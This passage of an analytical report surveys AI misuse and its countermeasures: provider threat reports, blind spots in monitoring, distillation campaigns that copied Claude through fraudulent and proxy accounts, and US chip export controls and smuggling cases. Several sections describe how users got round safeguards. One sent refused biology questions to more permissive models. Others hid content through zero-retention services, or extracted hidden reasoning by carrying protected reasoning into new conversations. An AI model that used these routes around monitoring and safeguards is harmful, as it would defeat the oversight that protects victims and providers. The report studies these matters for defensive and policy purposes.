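Providers also publish accounts of real misuse. The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) include large-scale extortion with Claude Code, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills.

By September 2026 the attacks were more ambitious. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware, and to rewrite the malware until it went undetected. A group in the Chinese city of Changsha, which included two undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations and searched around the clock for unknown software flaws. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased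 Claude model.

In one biology case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher could use only two of Anthropic's weakest, and Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. In another case, a user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm, but it concludes that it should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has verified.

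Nobody can calculate from these reports what share of hostile accounts providers catch, because a provider doesn't know how many it has missed. The cases are also not a random sample. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones for its September report, and Guru and colleagues picked their 832 accounts because there was enough detail to classify them.

The same problem affects trends. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study year and 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic reports no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models. This could mean that the safeguards work, that few attackers got access, or that some misuse went unnoticed. Anthropic's monitoring missed the contractors who used Mythos Preview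 without permission. OpenAI and Google, which have reported attempts to copy their own models, can likewise count only the attempts they detect.

A provider could roughly estimate the share of hostile accounts it catches by comparing its own detections with reports from victims and police. If they report 20 hostile accounts and the provider had already found 12 of them, this suggests that it catches about 60%. The estimate is too high if the attackers who fool the provider also fool their victims, which seems likely. The provider could instead hire testers to run mock attacks from ordinary accounts and count how many it detects. This would measure the detection rate directly, but only for attacks that the testers thought of.

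### What monitoring can't see

Some harmful projects look innocent even to someone who reads every message. The operators of the dating apps gave Claude instructions like those of an ordinary companion app. Nothing in the conversations showed that the users believed they were talking to real people or that the operators were charging them for it. In two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a buyer trying to get around European trade controls on Russia, because each request for a price or a supplier was ordinary.

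Attackers can also divide the work among several companies' models. After Anthropic's bans, the developer of the chikungunya platform changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. A blocked request is therefore weak evidence of prevented harm, because the user can get an answer seconds later from a rival's model if it is just as capable and has looser safeguards.

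Privacy contracts with zero data retention cause a different problem, because the provider agrees not to keep a customer's requests and answers. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators can't read the exchanges later or piece together a project from its parts. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and after the bans its users continued to reach Claude through companies with these contracts.

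Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want the same contracts, and Anthropic's threat reports add another by showing how much a provider can learn from its customers' conversations. Anthropic's investigators examined grant applications and internal progress reports, and worked out what one researcher had deliberately left vague. Keeping only the exchanges that a classifier flags would protect most customers' privacy, but it would not help much with a campaign like GTG-1002's, in which the individual requests looked harmless.

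Finally, an attacker can switch to an open-weight model, which requires no account. A banned attacker loses access to Claude but keeps the software it built around it, and anyone can now download similar attack software. In September 2025, switching would probably have forced GTG-1002 to accept a weaker model. Once an open model is good enough for the job, an attacker can switch with little loss, and the provider can no longer notice the attack and warn the victims.

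## Copying models through their APIs: the distillation campaigns against Claude

Some developers of open models train them partly on answers from closed ones. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. They collected more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). This method doesn't require access to Claude's weights, so laboratory security could not have stopped it.

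### What a copy gains and lacks

In distillation, engineers train one model, called the student, on the answers of another, called the teacher. The technique began as a way to make AI cheaper to run. Quanta Magazine traces it to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who wanted to avoid running many models side by side.

The student already assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a question x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, the engineers adjust the student's weights to reduce

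−Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. A token that the student considered 10% likely adds 2.3 to the sum, and one it considered 90% likely adds only 0.1. A company distilling its own model can also train on the teacher's internal probabilities, but an outsider usually gets only the text.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways a laboratory can use another company's model to train its own model, the student. The laboratory can have the other company's model write new training examples, spell out its reasoning step by step, clean up existing training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A good grader is most valuable when success is hard to check, for example when the student has to translate a large program into another programming language.

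The copier still needs a decent model to start from and the chips to train it. The student model mainly improves at whatever the copier asked about, and it learns little of the teacher's safety training. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, warns that a copy can therefore be good at coding but not refuse to help hackers. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about those subjects, though the company gives no figures.

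Unlike a thief who steals the weights, a copier has to collect answers for weeks and then do a lot of training to get an approximation of the model. The provider has a chance to interrupt this, but it can't take back the answers already collected. The law is also less clear than it is for stolen weights. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, but distillation itself is not illegal. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says it is an open question whether answers collected this way count as trade secrets, and suggests that laws against unauthorised computer access may fit better because the copiers used false credentials.

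### Anthropic's case against the three laboratories

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Some of Anthropic's grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Written-out reasoning; grades for other answers; uncontroversial replies to political questions | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and image analysis | The same kind of data matched senior employees' public profiles |
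| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Technical traces, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions and said other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms. It did not publish the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had hidden their traffic behind third-party routing services. Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, but did not name who was responsible. These reports make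 it unlikely that Anthropic invented the problem, but they do not confirm its counts.

None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, which is a narrower claim than denying that it had ever collected Claude's answers.

### About 670 exchanges per account

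The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, with 16 million exchanges spread across 24,000 accounts. A programmer who uses Claude every day could reach that total within weeks. A limit on each account would hardly help, because copiers could spread their exchanges across more accounts. With a cap of 300 exchanges per account, the same 16 million would take about 53,000 accounts. This would raise the copiers' costs, but one proxy network was already running more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

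Daily figures can be calculated from later disclosures. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a letter that Anthropic sent to two senators in June. Anthropic's September threat report gives figures for several other campaigns. The OpenAI figures come from the company's account of a campaign in July, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The Z.AI row assumes that Anthropic's counts of accounts and exchanges cover the same ten days.

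| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 day | 860 |
| Z.AI | 770,000 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | Mostly 2 days | 2 |

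A limit of 100 requests a day would have slowed only Z.AI, and Alibaba at the peak of its campaign, and it would have annoyed many honest programmers. Classifiers that detect harmful requests don't help much either, because most of the copied exchanges were about ordinary coding and reasoning.

The provider therefore has to link the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. In Anthropic's example, one prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set.

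Unauthorised resellers, known as proxy services or transfer stations, make these links harder to find by mixing copiers' traffic with that of ordinary customers.

Anthropic says that by the summer Moonshot and DeepSeek were secretly forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping answers for training. Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi. Because these requests come from real people with unrelated tasks, they are much less repetitive, which makes the copying harder to detect. The requests also revealed other people's secrets to Anthropic, including surveillance data from a user who was probably connected to the Chinese military.

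A company can copy a model without having an account with its developer. The Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with them.

The developer may also see only part of the traffic. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share the customer's inputs or the model's answers with the developer. CNAS points out that a copier can spread requests over several such hosts so that each sees only some of them.

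### What the providers changed

In February Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts. It tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It also shared technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It has since begun to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against a whole campaign. Users it finds suspicious can lose access unless they prove their identity.

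These measures did not end the copying. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It counted 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, about 80 times the figure it had given in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase. But when Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

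Anthropic and OpenAI have also tried to make their models' answers less useful for training. They hide the full reasoning, which can contain steps that the final answer leaves out, and show users a summary. The API also returns the full reasoning in protected form so that the model can continue from it later. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by taking the protected reasoning from one conversation into another and getting Claude to write it out. OpenAI saw people try the same method on its models and said that individuals associated with Moonshot were central to the effort.

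Both companies have since tied the reasoning more closely to its original conversation. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI's API now discards the reasoning if someone alters the messages before it, and that older models with weaker safeguards can't read it. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a similar restriction for new API accounts.

OpenAI has published the clearest measurements. In its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These are large reductions, but OpenAI tested its own product. At 0.2%, a million attempts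 would still recover reasoning 2,000 times, though OpenAI would have many chances to detect them.

Independent researchers extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models in early July. After they reported this to the companies, the same attacks no longer worked.

Hiding the reasoning may not hinder copiers much, though. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that OpenAI trained two versions of the same student model, one on the teacher model's exact reasoning and the other on what users normally see. After the initial training, the first version was usually better at hacking tasks. After further training, it was better only when both versions could use the most computation tested, and the second version was better with less. A copier can therefore still learn from visible answers, which a provider can't hide from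 its customers.

The most direct evidence from a real campaign comes from Z.AI, which tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3. It found that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and gave up on Fable. Its employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Z.AI could therefore still collect similar material from other models.

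Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it has never offered to the general public. Limiting access presumably helps, but Anthropic may also have missed some attempts.

American security agencies recommend that providers take the harsher step of subtly altering answers when they suspect distillation. A copier who doesn't notice would train on bad data. But if the provider suspects the wrong customer, a legitimate company gets worse answers without warning. If the company were blocked or asked for identification instead, it would at least know to complain.

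### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

The strongest claim about distillation's importance comes from the agencies behind that recommendation, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. In September 2026 they called it the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development, which they inferred from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. But their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 the following month, so only later versions of DeepSeek's models could have been trained on their outputs, not the R1 that alarmed Washington in January 2025.

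The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks Fable probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher because of the timing. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in K3's training, but the suspension in June limited its access to at most about 25 days before government testers reported on K3 on 23 July.

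CNAS bases its argument on quantity, citing Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. It says each laboratory's share would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. That is an exaggeration, because an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large. The shares were also far from equal. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 data. This objection applies only to the February figures, because the campaigns of mid-2026 were much larger.

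The number of answers collected is a poor guide to how much a student model learns, since a few thousand well-chosen answers may teach it more than millions of routine ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

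CNAS also argues that successful companies in a competitive market would not keep distilling other companies' models if it didn't help them. This is probably right, but distillation can be useful without being the main reason for a company's progress.

Sceptics accept that distillation helps. Beren (*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, 2026) calls training on a strong model's answers an efficient way to get a student model started on reasoning, but says it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert thinks it helps most when a laboratory enters a field where American models are well ahead, such as difficult physics problems. The laboratory then still has to produce and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning to build a model like Kimi K3.

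The history of the gap is also ambiguous. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, an American think tank that favours action against distillation, shows the best Chinese model trailing the best American one on Epoch's index by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025 and about 9 that November. If the copying began in late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give, it can explain only the last part of the narrowing, and the gap then grew while the copying continued. But Chinese laboratories might have fallen further behind without the copying. They have far fewer chips than American ones, and according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined.

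A good experiment to measure how much distillation helps would train the same large model twice, with and without the copied data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders don't have the data. Smaller tests by Epoch AI found that distillation clearly improved models on particular benchmarks. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* cites a study that ranked Qwen-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 at or near the top for signs of distillation. The ranking is evidence that these models learned from others, but it doesn't measure how much they gained.

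On this evidence, copying probably saves Chinese laboratories time and money on particular skills, but nobody has shown that they would stall without it. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. If so, better API controls might widen the gap between open and closed models, but only temporarily.

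### NSTM-4 and the threat of sanctions

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The administration promised to share what it knew with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices with them, and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable, but the memorandum imposed no penalties. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* says the memorandum needed specific accountability mechanisms and a policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

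Kratsios wrote that unauthorised copies do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking abilities of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. A laboratory can combine several teacher models with its own training, so the student need not always do worse than its teachers.

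The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the laboratories and proxy services responsible. Officials would publish the list and decide whether to add those named to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets. The bill would still need to pass the full House and the Senate, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

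American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The three agencies published their advisory in September. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department still referred to earlier statements such as Bessent's. Meanwhile, Chinese developers had asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection.

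An Entity List entry would probably not deter a laboratory from copying models. The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the list in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic still attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to it in June and July 2026. A listing adds little to Anthropic's refusal to serve Z.AI, which Z.AI got round with proxy accounts. Freezing the assets of the proxy services might do more, since many laboratories depend on those services. Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, and American companies that build on Chinese open models could face legal trouble.

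The government could help more cheaply by clarifying antitrust law. AI companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but they share less than they could because they aren't sure what the law allows. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing information about cyberattacks. A similar statement on distillation would let AI companies compare suspicious accounts while a campaign is still running.

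## Chip smuggling and the US rule on remote computing

A laboratory that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 19 November 2026 it extended the restrictions to data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese companies. How much these restrictions hamper Chinese developers depends on how many chips they can smuggle, buy under licence or make in China.

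### Why chips are easier to control than weights

A chip control that works most of the time is still useful, because chips can't be copied. If smugglers bring in a tenth of the chips that Chinese companies want, those companies get only a tenth of the capacity. But once one copy of a model's weights leaks, anyone can make more, so a control that stops 99 thefts out of 100 has still failed. Chips also age, so a developer that wants to keep up has to get each new generation.

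Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, so a government can influence the whole supply through a few companies. Sales and shipments of chips also create invoices and customs records. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and needs a lot of electricity and cooling.

Chips are harder to control after the first sale because they pass through distributors, server makers and cloud companies, and nobody routinely checks where they end up. US officials have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but ways of locating every chip remotely are still mostly proposals.

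### What a thief needs to run stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights also needs chips to run it, but not many. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Spheron, a seller of cloud computing, so thirteen could just hold the weights. Two servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running the model. At four bits per parameter, the model would fit on one server.

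If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, two servers cost $32 an hour. RAND's professional hacker working alone, with a budget of $10,000, could rent them for about 13 days.

The computation is also modest. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. AISI usually limited each attempt at attacking a simulated network to 100 million tokens. If 50 billion of the trillion parameters are active at a time, processing that many tokens takes about 10^19 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations uses ten million times as many.

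Chip controls can therefore do little to stop a criminal group from running one stolen or downloaded model. An intelligence service capable of stealing closed weights could certainly also get the 16 chips needed to run them. The controls matter more when someone wants to run thousands of copies, sell a model to millions of customers, or train the next one.

### Renting chips that China can't import

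As the US tightened its chip controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that companies built data centres there largely to rent computing capacity to Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS forbade companies to export advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not specify whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and rented out access to them.

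BIS's guidance of May 2025 left much of this business unrestricted. According to Akin, a supplier might need a licence if it knew that its chips would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A company training an ordinary commercial model could apparently rent the chips it was not allowed to buy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also formally rescinded the licence requirement for model weights. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the administration was divided.

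### What the rule requires

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there also count. The group covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to a TechCrunch count relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). BIS will judge applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial in the abandoned rule on weights.

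Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners, and to keep records of the answers. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains that if the centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

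The licence requirement continues after the chips are delivered, so a centre that starts with only Brazilian customers needs a licence if it later takes on enough Chinese ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS counts data centres together if their networks let them share work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among such buildings. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote computing used to train a model for a Chinese company, so hiring a foreign contractor to do the training doesn't avoid the requirement.

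Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions".

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for each user, if they don't generate content and someone files the required information. This use is large and mostly harmless, but a customer could train a language model on the same chips at other times, so the operator would have to check what its customers were running as well as who they were.

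A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for approved companies.

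BIS also made it harder for Chinese companies to have advanced chips made abroad. Chip factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced chip is subject to the controls, and they have fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer comes from certain countries. Holland & Knight expects the rule to cause immediate disruption for designers in Israel, too, if they do not already have BIS's approval.

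### How much computing is 12,000,000 units?

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. In *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, Chiao (2023) gives the example of a chip that performs 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which scores 150 × 16 = 2,400. Multiplying by the length in bits stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works faster on shorter, less precise numbers.

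Spheron lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is 15,832 units, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

TechCrunch's figure is about 750. The count is the same for the newer H200, which has more memory but the same processor.

The time these chips would need for a training run is

t = F × b / (P × 10^12 × u),

where F is the number of operations in the run, b is the number of bits, P is the total processing performance, and u is utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. With 16-bit numbers and a utilisation of 40%, 758 H100s perform 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second.

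| Size of training run | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10^25, the EU's threshold for the most capable models | 13 months | 6 months |
| 2 × 10^25, the largest known Chinese runs | 2.1 years | 13 months |
| 10^26, the threshold in China's draft | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

No developer would spend ten years training one model. A developer would need about 32,500 H100s, or 43 times the threshold, to finish a run of 10^26 operations in three months with 16-bit numbers. If BIS had wanted to stop only runs of this size, it could have set the limit at about 500 million units.

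The low threshold makes more sense if BIS wants to limit Chinese companies' total computing capacity. BIS emphasises training advanced models in its summary, but later mentions running them too. With 758 H100s, a company could fine-tune large models, run experiments and serve many customers. It could also run about 1,300 of the 100-million-token attacks described above every day, even if the chips reached only 10% of their peak speed.

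Companies could also evade a low threshold. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly and would then probably count as linked. But it could use each site to serve a different group of customers. Small-time criminals, wherever they come from, rent far too few chips to reach the threshold.

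### Can BIS regulate a foreign landlord?

BIS had earlier advised that cloud services, including rented computing capacity, are not exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS appears to claim more authority in the new rule than it did in that advice. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, but issued the rule without waiting for the Act.

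The rule has a better legal basis than the June order against Anthropic when it restricts chip sales, because the chips physically cross a border. Its basis is weaker when it restricts who can rent chips that a Malaysian company already owns. BIS treats the change in use as a new transfer within the country, although no chip moves.

BIS also says that many of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. If a court accepted those claims, operators who had relied on the earlier advice could face penalties. Such penalties seem unfair to companies that asked for guidance and followed it, but the risk also gives those companies a reason to apply for a licence before the deadline.

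An operator outside the US that ignored BIS would still want Nvidia's next chips. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy. These threats are probably more effective than a fine that an American court might never collect. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

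Identifying the customer is harder. A Chinese developer could rent through a front company in a third country, much as some laboratories used resellers to reach Claude. The rule covers such indirect access, but the operator or BIS has to notice it. An operator should find it easier to investigate one customer using 700 chips than Anthropic does to investigate thousands of small accounts, but operators have little reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time.

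The licensing requirement also burdens companies with no connection to China. A Brazilian bank that wants its own cluster of advanced chips now has to wait for a licence, while an American company building one nearby is exempt. The bank may rent from the American company instead, which gives BIS a more cooperative operator to deal with and American cloud companies an advantage. Dechert warns lenders that a delayed licence can hold up a data centre, cut its revenue and reduce the value of the chips that secure its loans.

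### Estimates of smuggling, and the prosecutions

Smuggling lets Chinese companies avoid both the sales ban and the rule on renting. In 2025, researchers at CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because the researchers had to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports of individual deals.

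The smuggled chips were of several types and went to many buyers. If they had all been H100s held by one developer, 10,000 chips, the low end of the range, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in almost ten months, and 140,000, the high end, could do it in three weeks. If the middle estimate is roughly right, smuggling is large enough to affect what Chinese developers can train.

A Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case about exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. More recently, the authorities arrested a Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore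 company*. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that is about 7,500 chips, ten times the threshold in the new rule.

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations that together involve billions of dollars' worth of chips. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* also reports the Commerce Department's claim that penalties in export cases are 18 times as high as under Biden. These figures are good evidence that large-scale smuggling happens, although not everyone charged will be convicted. They don't show whether smuggling is growing, because increased enforcement also uncovers more cases.

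### The allegations against Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia. A sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion worth of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* attributes the figure to trade records that The New York Times obtained. At $40,000 a chip, $4.8 billion would buy about 120,000 chips.

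Megaspeed faces two accusations. One is that it moved chips into China, which would be smuggling. Tom's Hardware mentions an October 2025 investigation that valued these chips at around $2 billion. The other, which Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy* attributes to Bloomberg, is that Megaspeed rented capacity to the Chinese company Alibaba. Renting could have given Chinese developers much of the same benefit without any chip entering China, and it was not clearly illegal before November 2026.

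On 17 November the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published an account of their investigation. Commerce had noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. It has announced no charges against Megaspeed.

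The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Megaspeed went on the list. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had given it permission to ship. If both statements are true, the sales ban failed because officials approved the shipments, rather than through clever smuggling, while their own department had doubts about the customer.

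Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In December 2025 it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had each inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers. Nvidia says a thorough investigation in 2025 debunked the claims of diversion, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* reports that in November 2026 Megaspeed repeated that its business was lawful and said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. Authorities in Singapore are separately investigating Megaspeed over suspected fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers.

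The inspections are some evidence against smuggling if the inspectors counted every chip and checked that each was the one Nvidia had sold, but no public account gives that detail. The inspections can't cover the chips that arrived in early 2026, after Megaspeed's statement. They also do little to test the accusation about Alibaba, because a chip doesn't have to move to be rented to a Chinese company.

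### How much the controls hold back Chinese developers

Chinese laboratories seem to be short of chips, judging by their smaller training runs and computing budgets. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the rule arrived. They would have had less reason to hurry if they had enough good chips at home.

The best Chinese models are nevertheless strong. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. If better methods keep halving the requirement about every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited, and everyone learns them, a developer with k times less computation can match a leading model after about

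8 × log₂(k) months.

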